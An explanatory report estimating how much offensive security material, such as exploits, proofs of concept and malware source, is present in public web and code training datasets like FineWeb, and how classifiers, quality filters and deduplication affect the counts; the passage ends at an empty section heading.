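# How much offensive security material is in public web and code data, and where it comes from

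## What counts as offensive security material, and how does it get into training data?

Offensive security material is text and code that shows how to attack a computer system. It ranges from short programs that demonstrate a single flaw to the source code of viruses. Researchers, students, companies and criminals all publish it on the open web. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on web pages and public code in bulk, so some of this material ends up in the training data. A developer who wants a model to be less useful to attackers can try to filter it out before training. How hard this is depends on how much of it there is and how well a program can tell it apart from ordinary writing about computers. Developers count training text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and a large training set contains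 trillions of them.

### The kinds of material

The table below lists the main kinds. The first three examples concern the same imaginary photo-album program.

| Kind | What it is | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability record | A public entry that describes a flaw in a product. Most entries carry a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2021-42288 | An entry stating that version 2.1 of the program shows private albums to visitors without a password |
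| Exploit | Code or input that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what it should not | A web request that makes the program hand over a private album |
| Proof of concept (PoC) | A small program that its author publishes to show that an exploit is possible | A script that fetches one test picture from the author's own computer and then stops |
| CTF write-up | A participant's account of solving a task in a hacking competition ("capture the flag") | A student's blog post about finding a secret phrase on a practice website |
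| Penetration-testing guide | Instructions for testing a system's defences by attacking it with the owner's permission | A checklist of login-page settings that a tester should examine |
| Malware source | The source code of software that someone wrote to do harm | The code of a 1990s virus that runs only on long-obsolete computers |
| Malware analysis report | A researcher's description of what a piece of malware does and how to recognise it | A company's list of the file names that a virus leaves behind |

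All seven kinds are security text, which means any document about computer security. Offensive material is a subset that consists of exploits, proofs of concept, competition write-ups, attack guides and malware source. Vulnerability records and malware analysis reports usually fall outside it, because they describe a flaw or an attack without giving the means to carry out an attack. But some records link to an exploit, and some analysis reports reproduce parts of the malware's code.

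### Why one page serves attacker and defender

Both defenders and attackers can use this material. Administrators use vulnerability records to decide which programs to update, but attackers can also use them to learn which outdated programs to look for. A company can run a proof of concept to check that its fix works, and an intruder may need only small changes to use the same code against someone else's server. Some people who learn from competition write-ups go on to defend networks for a living, and penetration testers are hired to use the same techniques as criminals.

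Teams that build AI models for defenders therefore collect attack material on purpose. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, hand-picked sources for a security analysts' assistant, including competition write-ups, collections of hacking techniques and tutorials for "ethical" hackers. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) at the network company Cisco, in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, gave extra weight to text about attackers' tactics and techniques when training a model intended for defensive practitioners. They also discuss WhiteRabbitNeo, whose developers started from the same family of base models and tuned theirs for offensive tasks.

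The amount of security text can be much larger than the amount of offensive material. The curated collection behind RedSage holds about 850 million tokens, of which its builders labelled 37.8 million, or roughly 4 percent, as offensive skills. That share reflects what one team chose to gather, so it is not an estimate for the web. It also depends on the labels, since the manuals for common penetration-testing tools are in a separate category. A filter that removed every page about security would remove a lot of text on standards, patches and safe configuration along with the attack guides.

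### From a web page to a training set

Most open web training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. The best-documented example is FineWeb, a cleaned English set of about 15 trillion tokens, and most measurements of security text are based on it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made from 96 snapshots.

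They extracted the main text from the raw code of each page, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. They then used a blocklist to remove adult sites and kept only pages that a language detector scored at least 0.65 for English. Further rules removed pages with heavy repetition or other signs of poor quality. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps.

The next step was deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents. The software compared documents by their five-word sequences, grouped those that were at least about 75 percent alike, and kept one from each group. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately because models trained on the result scored better than models trained on data deduplicated across all snapshots. That left 20 trillion tokens, which a last round of quality rules cut to 15 trillion. Because repeats across snapshots remain,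 a page that stayed online for years can be counted many times in FineWeb, once for each snapshot that captured it.

A page in Common Crawl may still never reach a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two monthly crawls had captured 36 such pages. A search of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one of them, with a timestamp that matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. The language detector had rated its gibberish as English with a confidence of 0.985. Nonsense pages are a special case, so their survival rate can't be used to estimate that of exploit write-ups. But the search does show that the filters drop most pages of some kinds while letting through text that no human editor would keep.

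FineWeb is also only a stand-in for the data the largest developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, as Penedo and colleagues point out, and apply unpublished filters.

### From a code repository to a training set

Programmers publish their code in repositories, mostly on the website GitHub, and the non-profit archive Software Heritage copies them. The Stack v2, a large open code training set, comes from that archive. In *Name of the Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) started from the archive as it stood in September 2023 and took only the latest version of the main branch of every GitHub repository.

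They then sorted files by licence, but had no project-level licence information for about 97 percent of repositories, so they ran software that looked for licence texts inside the files. They kept files with permissive licences or no licence, so a proof of concept uploaded without a licence remains eligible. They excluded files under commercial licences, as well as those under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who reuses the code to share the result on the same terms.

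Lozhkov and colleagues used further filters to remove files that looked like data or machine-generated code. They removed near-duplicates much as is done for web pages, with a similarity threshold of 70 percent. When several repositories held the same file, they preferred the copy from the repository with more stars (users' marks of approval) and more forks (copies of the repository under other users' accounts). They also removed personal information, files they identified as malicious, and the code of developers who had asked to be left out. The finished training set contains more than 900 billion tokens of code, discussions, notebooks and documentation.

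Code repositories also add prose to training data. They contain explanatory files in Markdown, a simple text format, and the full StarCoder2 training data included more than 80 million of these. Hacking guides are often stored in repositories too. For instance, one of the collections of example attack inputs that Suryanto and colleagues used is on GitHub. Searching only web pages or only program files will therefore miss some attack guides.

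### Why nobody can look up the answer

Developers of the models that most people use do not allow the obvious approach, which is to search the training data. Penedo and colleagues describe the methods for selecting training text as closely guarded trade secrets, and even companies that let anyone download a finished model usually keep its data private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Wan and colleagues had revised the questions and added new companies between the two years, which may explain part of the fall.

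European law has since forced some limited disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and that enforcement began a year later. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the form limits detail to protect trade secrets.

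OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", names Common Crawl, and mentions source code and technical documentation. For the websites that OpenAI crawled itself, it gives only broad categories, such as research repositories and community sites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that no provider had listed the particular websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not state which version. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* overview now counts 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to lack a required one. Even a carefully completed summary would not show how much security text was used, because the form has no field for the share of any topic.

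The best evidence comes instead from people who set out to collect security text. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), at the security company Trend Micro, wanted to train a model for security work but found no suitable open collection. In *Primus*, they assembled about 191 million tokens from reputable sources, judged that this was a small fraction of the security text on the web, and searched FineWeb for the rest. Suryanto and colleagues later searched a larger version of FineWeb. Kassianik and colleagues ran their own crawler, partly because they thought FineWeb's filters were unsuited to security writing.

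These teams wanted good training material for an assistant, so they counted anything about security and had no reason to separate attack from defence. They also published enough about their methods for others to judge the numbers, which the large developers have not done.

### How a program finds security text

The simplest way to search billions of pages is with a word list. Kassianik and colleagues tried a list of about 800 security terms, counting a document as relevant if it contained any of them. The list caught most of the security documents, but also many unrelated ones. A companion report on a later model, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), identifies "policy", "secure" and "sandbox" as terms in a similar list that caused false matches because they also have everyday meanings.

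A classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples, does better. It scores each new document for one property, here whether the document is about security. Yu and colleagues used their own collection as the positive examples and random FineWeb pages, ten times as many, as the negative ones. Suryanto and colleagues trained theirs on millions of texts from Reddit, the question-and-answer network StackExchange and a research archive, labelled using forum categories, tags and keywords. Whoever runs the classifier must choose a threshold, the score above which a document counts as security text.

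Recall and precision measure how well the classifier works. Recall is the share of all security documents that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are about security.

Suppose that 500 out of 100,000 web pages are about security. A classifier flags 450 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,500 pages, which adds 995. Its recall is 450 out of 500, or 90 percent, but its precision is 450 out of 1,445, or only 31 percent. On a test set with 500 security pages and 500 others, the same classifier would make just five wrong flags, and its precision would be 99 percent. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but security pages are so rare in the first that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

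Published test results may overstate how precise these classifiers are on web data, where security material is a small share of the text. Kassianik and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.924 for a classifier trained on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents. Suryanto and colleagues report 93.8 percent precision, 90.2 percent recall and 97.3 percent accuracy on about 2,460 texts. Those three figures are consistent only if security texts made up a far larger share of the test set than of the web, so the classifier's precision on FineWeb could be noticeably lower.

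Yu and colleagues tested their classifier on FineWeb by sampling 50 pages from each of several score bands and having GPT-4o judge whether each page was about security. In the higher bands, more than 60 percent were. The proportion fell below half for scores under 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they set the threshold there to keep their training set mostly about security. A lower threshold would miss less security text, but someone trying not to discard innocent pages would need a much higher one. At a threshold of 0.9, the same classifier selects less than a twelfth as many tokens from the same corpus.

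## How much security text is in web crawls?

Two teams have used classifiers to search all of FineWeb for security text. The RedSage team (Suryanto et al.) flagged 0.52 percent of its tokens, and the Primus team (Yu et al.) flagged about 0.1 percent. Both figures include pages flagged by mistake and leave out pages the classifiers missed. Neither team corrected for these errors, and doing so could change either figure several-fold.

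### The RedSage count

Suryanto and colleagues used a version of ModernBERT, a small open language model, to search 104 subsets of FineWeb for security text. The subsets cover crawls from summer 2013 to December 2024 and hold 17.2 trillion tokens in about 24.5 billion documents. The model flagged about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or roughly 67 billion words.

Their paper gives two different shares for this result. A table lists 0.52 percent of tokens and 0.51 percent of documents, while the text gives about 0.77 percent. The token counts support the table, since 89.8 billion out of 17.2 trillion is 0.52 percent. A share of 0.77 percent would require about 132 billion flagged tokens.

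Pelofske, Liebrock and Urias (2021) assembled this classifier's training examples in *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool*. They wanted far more labelled text than anyone could read, so they used labels that each site's users had already supplied. On Reddit, they counted posts in 40 security forums as security text and posts in the 100 most popular forums as other text. On StackExchange, they used topic tags. In the research archive, they combined a keyword search with the archive's own category for cryptography and security. About 218,000 of the 9.27 million texts, or 2.4 percent, were labelled as security text. Suryanto and colleagues removed very short texts, which left 4.62 million.

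Labels of this kind were used partly because they can capture slang that an outside reader might miss. But they depend on where someone posted, so a question about salaries in a security forum counts as security text, while a plea for help with a hacked account in a popular forum does not. The classifier was also trained mostly on short texts and applied mostly to longer ones. Reddit posts in the collection average fewer than 100 words, while the average FineWeb document has about 700 tokens, or more than 500 words.

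### The Primus count

Yu and colleagues used TinyBERT, an even smaller model, and kept 20.3 million documents from FineWeb. These documents contain 15.3 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the about 15 trillion in FineWeb's original version. Many were duplicates, and the deduplicated set that the team released as *Primus-FineWeb* has 2.57 billion tokens.

The classifier gave very low scores to a lot of security text. GPT-4o judged pages that scored near the threshold of 0.003, and about half were about security. If the scores were probabilities, only about 3 in 1,000 of those pages would have been.

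The training examples probably explain why. More than four fifths of the entries in the team's own collection are short vulnerability records, which few web pages resemble. The examples of other text were random FineWeb pages, and some of these must have been about security. The collection has about 675,000 entries, and the team used ten times as many random pages, which would be some 6.7 million. If between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of those were security text, 7,000 to 34,000 security pages were mislabeled in the training data. These would have been ordinary web pages about security, the kind the classifier later had to find.

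The threshold is also imprecise. Yu and colleagues made their score bands narrower at the low end, where most of the text lies, but sampled only 50 pages from each. If half the pages in a band are about security, a sample of 50 can easily show anything from 36 to 64 percent. The true crossing point could therefore be somewhat above or below 0.003, and even a small shift would move a lot of text across the threshold.

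At a threshold of 0.9, only 2.0 million documents and 1.21 billion tokens remain, or 0.008 percent of FineWeb. More than 90 percent of the tokens in the larger set are therefore in pages that score between 0.003 and 0.9, and most of the sampled pages in that range were about security. A developer who removed only pages above 0.9 would leave most of the security text in place.

These samples also give a rough minimum. If at least half of the 15.3 billion tokens are about security, FineWeb contains at least 7 or 8 billion tokens of security text, or 0.05 percent of the dataset. The samples don't give a maximum, because there is a thousand times as much text below the threshold as above it. If one in 1,000 tokens below the threshold came from a security page, that would add another 15 billion tokens.

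### The same classifier on another dataset

Yu and colleagues later needed more text to train a larger model, so they turned to a second English dataset made from Common Crawl. *Nemotron-CC*, by Su, Kong and colleagues, describes the dataset as 6.3 trillion tokens, with 4.4 trillion of original web text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text. Yu's team scored it with the classifier they had trained for FineWeb. This time they checked 1,000 documents per score band, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

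The classifier's highest scores were unreliable. Fewer than half of the sampled documents scoring above 0.98 were about security, so raising the threshold that high would have left mostly irrelevant pages. Yu and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had trained the classifier on FineWeb rather than on the dataset they were scoring. Both datasets come from Common Crawl and differ mainly in how their makers cleaned and extended the text, so even differences in processing can make a classifier less reliable.

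The team therefore dropped everything above 0.98, along with short documents, most of which were also off topic. They then counted what remained at several lower limits. The shares in this table are relative to all 6.3 trillion tokens.

| Lowest score kept | Tokens kept | Share of Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.22 billion | 0.04% |
| 0.30 | 4.07 billion | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 6.02 billion | 0.10% |
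| 0.0175 | 8.31 billion | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 10.97 billion | 0.17% |
| 0.0075 | 13.10 billion | 0.21% |

The count keeps growing as the limit falls, and the last step in the table, from 0.01 to 0.0075, adds a fifth to the total. If security text were sharply different from other text, the count would level off at some point. Many web pages touch on security without being devoted to it, such as a bank's advice on passwords or a review of a router, and any count depends on how many of these it includes.

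The share in the bottom row is also about twice what the same classifier found in FineWeb, even though the lower limit is stricter and the short documents have been removed. Different cleaning rules might have kept more security text, the synthetic part might contain more of it, or the classifier might make more mistakes on this dataset. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

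### Why the two FineWeb counts differ

RedSage's count is almost six times as large as that of Primus.

| | RedSage | Primus |
|---|---|---|
| Text searched | 17.2 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Examples of security text | Forum posts, research papers | Mostly vulnerability records and company web pages |
| Examples of other text | Posts from popular forums, other questions and papers | Random FineWeb pages |
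| Documents flagged | About 125 million | 20.3 million |
| Tokens flagged | 89.8 billion | 15.3 billion |
| Share of tokens | 0.52% | 0.10% |

RedSage's larger corpus explains little of the difference. If Primus had found the same share of security text in 17.2 trillion tokens, its count would have been about 15 percent higher, and RedSage's would still have been five times as large.

The training examples probably matter more, since a classifier learns from them what counts as security text. A page about removing a virus from a laptop resembles many security forum posts but has little in common with a vulnerability record, so RedSage's classifier is likely to accept more everyday advice. Both definitions are valid, but someone who wants to filter out attack guides may find that much of the additional text in the larger count is harmless.

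The threshold alone could explain the gap. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.003 multiplied the Primus count by more than 12, twice the factor separating the two teams' figures. A team with a different purpose would have chosen a different threshold, which would have changed the count.

The remaining possibility is that many of the pages RedSage flagged are not about security. Its published test precision of 93.8 percent seems to rule this out, but the test results do not fit what happened on FineWeb.

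### What RedSage's test results imply for the web

The three test figures from Suryanto and colleagues (93.8 percent precision, 90.2 percent recall and 97.3 percent accuracy) are enough to work out the makeup of their test set. Let p be the share of the texts that were about security:

- The classifier missed 9.8 percent of the security texts, which is 0.098p of the whole set.
- It correctly flagged 0.902p. These were 93.8 percent of all flags, so the wrong flags came to 0.902p × 6.2 / 93.8, or about 0.060p.
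- The errors add up to 0.158p. Accuracy of 97.3 percent means that they were 2.7 percent of the set, so p is about 17 percent.

The test set had about 420 security texts and 2,040 others. The classifier found 380 of the security texts and wrongly flagged 25 of the others, a false-positive rate of about 1.2 percent. Rounding in the published figures hardly affects this rate.

At that rate, a search of 24.5 billion documents would produce about 300 million wrong flags, but the classifier flagged only 125 million documents in total. The exact false-positive rate on FineWeb is unknown, but even if every flag was wrong, it was no more than 0.51 percent, less than half the rate in the test.

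The false-positive rate may have been lower on the web because most web pages, such as recipes and football reports, are much harder to mistake for security text than a forum post about network settings. But if the rate changed this much between the test set and the web, recall may have changed too, so the test results can't be used to correct the count.

Because the false-positive rate is missing, the table below shows what RedSage's 125 million flagged documents would mean at different rates, assuming that recall stayed at 90.2 percent.

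| Wrong flags per 1,000 other pages | Share of flagged pages that are about security | True share of security pages in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.57% (139 million pages) |
| 1 | 80% | 0.46% (112 million) |
| 2.5 | 51% | 0.29% (71 million) |
| 4 | 22% | 0.12% (30 million) |

With no false positives, the true share would be slightly above RedSage's figure, because the classifier would still miss a tenth of the security pages. If it wrongly flagged four in every 1,000 pages, the true share would be close to the Primus figure, and nearly four fifths of the pages RedSage flagged would be unrelated to security. Four in 1,000 is only a third of the error rate in the team's own test. If recall on the web was below 90.2 percent, all the shares in the last column would be higher, and at half that recall they would roughly double.

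Pelofske and colleagues showed that error rates can depend strongly on the kind of text. They trained seven models on each of their three sources and tested each model on all three. One simple model trained on research papers wrongly flagged 3 percent of the other papers in the archive, 66 percent of the unrelated posts on StackExchange and 82 percent of those on Reddit. Across all tests on sources the models had not been trained on, false-positive rates ranged from 1 to 99 percent, and models missed anywhere from almost none to 51 percent of the security texts.

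Such extremes are unlikely for RedSage. The older models used only the words in a text, regardless of order, whereas ModernBERT processes whole passages, and Suryanto and colleagues trained it on all three sources together. But the training data included no web pages, which are a fourth kind of text.

Narrowing the range would take little work. *RedSage-CFW* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) released the part of the data used for training, about 13 million documents with some general educational text mixed in. Each document comes with its web address, source crawl and classifier score. Reading a few hundred of the flagged pages would give a direct estimate of precision for the more recent crawls. Estimating recall would be harder, because it would require finding security pages among the billions that the classifier rejected.

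### What FineWeb leaves out

The filters that turned Common Crawl into FineWeb may have removed more security text than other text. Kassianik and colleagues argue that software often classifies security writing as "non-English" because it is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They found that FineWeb's language filter would exclude useful material such as CVE descriptions. They also tested several quality filters on 1,000 documents from their raw data, comparing the results with a large language model's judgments. Some of the filters removed pages from the CVE database and from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the team dropped most of these rules.

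The share of security text could therefore be higher in Common Crawl as a whole than in FineWeb. A language filter may remove pages that are mostly exploit code even more often than it removes vulnerability records, because those pages contain less prose. This does not affect developers who train on FineWeb, but those who use looser filters, or special filters for technical pages, may take in more security text than either count suggests.

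For their model Foundation-Sec-8B, Kassianik and colleagues ran a crawler that started from a list of security websites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check. They added custom programs for well-known sources that such a crawler has trouble reaching. This brought in more than 4 tebibytes of raw files, which they reduced to just under 25 gibibytes of clean text, or 5.1 billion tokens.

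The clean text makes up about 0.6 percent of the raw data by size. This figure is close to RedSage's share but isn't comparable to it, because part of the reduction came from removing page layout and other clutter from the raw files. The crawl also targeted security pages from the start, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are on the web.

The number of tokens is more informative. A single crawl by one company found about 5 billion tokens of English text that its classifier judged relevant, after repeated paragraphs were removed. Classifier errors also distort this count less than they would a count from FineWeb, because a larger share of the crawled pages is about security. The English web is therefore unlikely to have much less security text than the Primus count suggests. It could have more, because the crawler reached only pages connected to its starting points.

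A newer training set of similar size is even less suited to estimating the share of security text in web crawls, because much of it would never appear in a crawl. *XekRung Technical Report* (Alibaba Security AGI Lab, 2026) describes a security model trained on 5 billion tokens of curated data. Some of the data came from the open web, including technical write-ups and forum posts. The rest included the company's internal documents, records from its security products, system logs, and code, including proof-of-concept exploits. The lab also used language models to write explanations for raw material that is hard to read.

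The FineWeb and Nemotron-CC counts also cover only English. Security researchers, students and criminals write in Chinese, Russian and many other languages, and developers of large models train on text in those languages. The English share may not apply to other languages, because there is little reason to expect that people write about security equally often in every language or that the filters treat each language alike.

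### Is the share growing?

Suryanto and colleagues also plotted the number and share of flagged documents for each of the 104 FineWeb subsets in order of crawl date. They report a steady increase from 2013 to 2024, which they attribute to the growing importance of cybersecurity.

The rising share of security text could partly reflect changes in which sites Common Crawl visits. Some of the increase might also come from pages that mention security only in passing. Websites now say more about privacy, passwords and two-step logins than they did in 2013, and a classifier may flag some of that text. Larger crawls alone can't explain the rise, since they would contain more of everything.

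Another possible error would make the plot understate the increase. Pelofske and colleagues published their collection in 2021, so the classifier learned no vocabulary that appeared later and may miss some newer security writing.

Each crawl captures old pages that are still online as well as new ones. If people rarely take down security guides, the number online can grow even when people publish them at the same rate. The trend therefore measures how much security text a crawler finds at a given time, rather than how much people wrote that year.

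The 0.52 percent figure averages more than a decade of data, so if the increase is real, the figure is too low for recent crawls. A developer who trains mainly on pages collected since 2024 should then expect a higher share than one who uses the whole archive.

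## How much do ordinary cleaning and deduplication already remove?

The counts from FineWeb cover only text that got through its cleaning. Several of the cleaning rules drop pages full of code or version numbers, so a web training set loses some security material before anyone tries to filter it out, but nobody has measured how much. Removing repeated pages from the security text found in FineWeb cut Primus's tokens by 83 percent and RedSage's by at least 48 percent.

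### Website blocklists

FineWeb's builders took their first cleaning steps from RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, blocked about 4.6 million web domains before they processed any text. The domains came from ten categories of a public list that a French university maintains. Adult sites make up 99 percent of the entries. Two of the other categories concern security. One covers phishing and malware sites and has 42,445 entries. The other has 421 entries and covers sites related to denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic. Phishing and malware sites try to trick or infect their visitors, so blocking them probably removes little text that teaches attacks.

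Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) has a hacking category, but Penedo and colleagues did not select it for RefinedWeb. An October 2024 copy of the list has only 304 hacking sites, compared with more than 4.6 million adult sites. Adding the category would not affect attack guides on general blogging platforms. Penedo and colleagues took some of these platforms off the RefinedWeb blocklist because they were mostly harmless. Before that correction, the whole list matched only 0.73 percent of 832 million pages.

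The FineWeb paper (Penedo et al.) cites the same university's list but mentions only the removal of adult content and doesn't list the categories used.

RefinedWeb also leaves out GitHub, Reddit, StackExchange and Wikipedia because developers often add these sites to their training data separately, so a count of security text in RefinedWeb would miss a lot of technical discussion. FineWeb does not exclude all of these sites, since its documentation mentions Wikipedia pages in the dataset.

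### The language filter

The next step uses fastText, a small classifier trained on Wikipedia articles, to estimate a page's language from short runs of characters. Version numbers, file paths and package names contain few of the runs common in English prose, such as "the" and "ing", so they lower a page's English score. FineWeb's threshold of 0.65 comes from RefinedWeb, where Penedo and colleagues noted that pages scoring lower usually contain no natural text.

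Kassianik and colleagues published one of the CVE records that score below this threshold. It describes a flaw in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, in one full sentence. The rest is dates, package names, version numbers and nine web addresses.

A single example can't show how many records the filter removes. A record's score also depends on its layout. RefinedWeb's software deletes web addresses before it checks the language, which might have raised this record's score. The filter is more likely to remove bare records than explanations of them, because explanations contain more prose. A news article about the same flaw, for example, would probably pass.

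Losing the records themselves may matter little to a developer, who can download them in bulk. Suryanto and colleagues collected 194,134 records from the US National Vulnerability Database, totaling only 60 million tokens.

### Rules against code and short lines

FineWeb also uses rules from C4, an older web dataset. One of these drops every page that contains a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in ordinary prose. This removes the whole page, including any explanation around the code. The secret phrases that players look for in hacking competitions usually contain curly brackets too, so the rule can remove a write-up that has no code in it. But a page whose only code is a list of typed commands or a short script may have no curly brackets and pass.

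Penedo and colleagues then added three rules of their own. The table shows how much text each rule removed in their test on a 2019 crawl. The last column lists the kinds of security page each rule seems most likely to remove, though they did not test this.

| FineWeb drops a page if | Tokens removed | Security pages at risk |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a curly bracket | 2.8% | Exploit code, competition write-ups |
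| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | Program output, lists of commands |
| At least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% | Logs, scan results |
| At least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% | Command summaries, version tables |

Suppose a competition write-up has ten paragraphs of explanation and 90 lines of program output without punctuation. Only 10 percent of its lines end in punctuation, so FineWeb drops the whole write-up, including the explanation.

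These percentages are large compared with the 0.52 percent of FineWeb that RedSage's classifier flagged as security text. If a fifth of the text the curly-bracket rule removed had been about security, the rule would have removed about as much security text as RedSage later found. The real fraction is unknown, but most pages with code have nothing to do with attacks.

Teams that wanted security text relaxed such rules. Yu and colleagues applied most of the C4 rules to the texts they had collected themselves, but left out the one on curly brackets and the one that deletes lines without final punctuation. Kassianik and colleagues described a page that failed the quality filter of another well-known system, which they did not name. The page is an entry from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and is mostly in full sentences. Quality rules can therefore remove readable security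 prose as well as code.

Such rules are still common. The documentation for NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's software for preparing training data, describes ready-made filters for length, punctuation and repetition.

Some of the code that web filters remove may re-enter training data through separate code datasets. FineWeb's builders warn that their dataset probably contains little code and advise users to consider adding a code dataset.

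### Does cleaning lower the share?

Cleaning reduces the amount of security text, but the share falls only if the rules remove security text more often than other text. In RefinedWeb, the quality rules removed about half of the documents that had passed the language filter. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 such pages are about security, and that the rules remove half of the others:

- If they also remove three of the five security pages, two remain among about 500 pages, and the share drops from 0.5 to 0.4 percent.
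- If they remove only one, four remain, and the share rises to 0.8 percent.

Security news and company pages are ordinary prose, so they probably survive FineWeb's filters more often than the spam and keyword lists the filters are meant to catch. Pages that consist mainly of exploit code or commands probably survive less often. A share measured in FineWeb therefore probably understates how common offensive material is on the web. The direction of the error is less certain for security text as a whole.

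### How MinHash finds copies

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long. FineWeb's builders instead used MinHash, a method that reduces each page to a short list of numbers. Similar pages are likely to have some of these numbers in common. The Primus and RedSage teams adopted the same settings:

1. List every sequence of five consecutive words on the page. "An attacker could read any private album" has three.
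2. Put each sequence through a hash function, a formula that turns text into a number. The numbers look random, but the same text always gives the same number. Keep the smallest one.
3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, and divide the resulting 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight.
4. Treat two pages as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
5. Link the matches into clusters. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together, even if A and C don't match directly. Keep one page from each cluster at random.

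This works because of a simple fact about the smallest numbers. Let s be the similarity of two pages, defined as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences on either page. For any one hash function, each of these sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two pages get the same result only if that sequence is one they share, and the chance of this is s. The chance that all eight numbers in a group agree is s⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 groups is

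1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity of two pages | Chance that they count as copies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% |

MinHash can make two kinds of mistake with security text. It may discard records of different vulnerabilities as copies, because records on the same website often share a template and differ only in a few names and numbers. It also keeps both write-ups when two people describe the same competition task in their own words, because the write-ups share few five-word sequences even though they teach the same thing.

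RefinedWeb added a stricter step, which deleted every occurrence of any passage of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one place. Unlike MinHash, which always leaves one copy of a page, this step could remove a proof of concept from RefinedWeb altogether if many websites had copied it exactly.

### Why FineWeb still contains repeats

FineWeb first used MinHash to remove copies across all crawl snapshots, working backwards from the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. It then switched to running MinHash within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion.

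The smaller version was worse for training, and a test on a snapshot from 2013 suggests why. The search for duplicates across all crawls had removed about 90 percent of that snapshot's text. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after taking out repeats within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls.

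They suspect that the harmful repeats are in clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few dozen copies of a page does more harm than good. A hacking tutorial that stays online for ten years would have only a few dozen copies.

### What was left of the two security collections

Yu and colleagues found many duplicates in the security text they had taken from FineWeb and removed them across all snapshots. Suryanto and colleagues did the same after mixing in general educational text to keep their model from losing general knowledge.

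| Collection | Before | After | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus, threshold 0.003 | 20.3 million documents, 15.3 billion tokens | 3.4 million documents, 2.57 billion tokens | 83% |
| Primus, threshold 0.9 | 2.0 million documents, 1.21 billion tokens | 0.39 million documents, 0.23 billion tokens | 81% |
| RedSage | 125 million documents, 89.8 billion tokens, without the general text | 52 million documents, 46.8 billion tokens, with the general text | 48% |

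Deduplication cut the larger Primus set to about a sixth of its documents. This is close to the result for FineWeb as a whole, where removing copies across snapshots cut the text to a fifth. Security text therefore seems to be repeated about as often as other web text, and thorough deduplication would leave its share of FineWeb roughly unchanged.

Deduplication removed more of RedSage's data than the reported figures suggest. Suryanto and colleagues report that it cut documents by 58.4 percent and tokens by 47.9 percent, but they compare the final mixture of security and general text with the security text alone. The general text added before deduplication equaled 30 percent of the security text. If that share was measured in tokens, the mixture started at about 117 billion tokens, and deduplication removed 60 percent of them.

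The 46.8 billion remaining tokens include at most about 27 billion tokens of general text, so the flagged security text must have shrunk to between 20 and 47 billion. The true figure is probably nearer 20 billion, because the team drew the general text at random from a pool of 100 billion tokens, where most pages would have had few copies, so deduplication would have removed little of it. At 20 billion, RedSage's collection would have shrunk to less than a quarter of its size, close to the Primus result.

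After deduplication, Primus found 2.57 billion tokens of text and RedSage found at least seven times as much, so duplication can't explain the gap between their original counts.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the amount of distinct text is a better guide to what a model can learn. Using pages that scored above 0.9, they trained one copy of a model on the 0.23 billion tokens left after deduplication and another on a random sample of the same size that still contained repeats. The model trained on distinct text did clearly better on multiple-choice questions about security. Removing copies across snapshots had brought little benefit for FineWeb, but FineWeb had trillions of tokens, and a small collection has less room for repeats.

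However, the larger counts are the ones to use for estimating the work of filtering, because a developer who filters FineWeb as published has to score every copy of a page and remove each one that contains attack material.

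## Which sources hold the material that teaches attacks?

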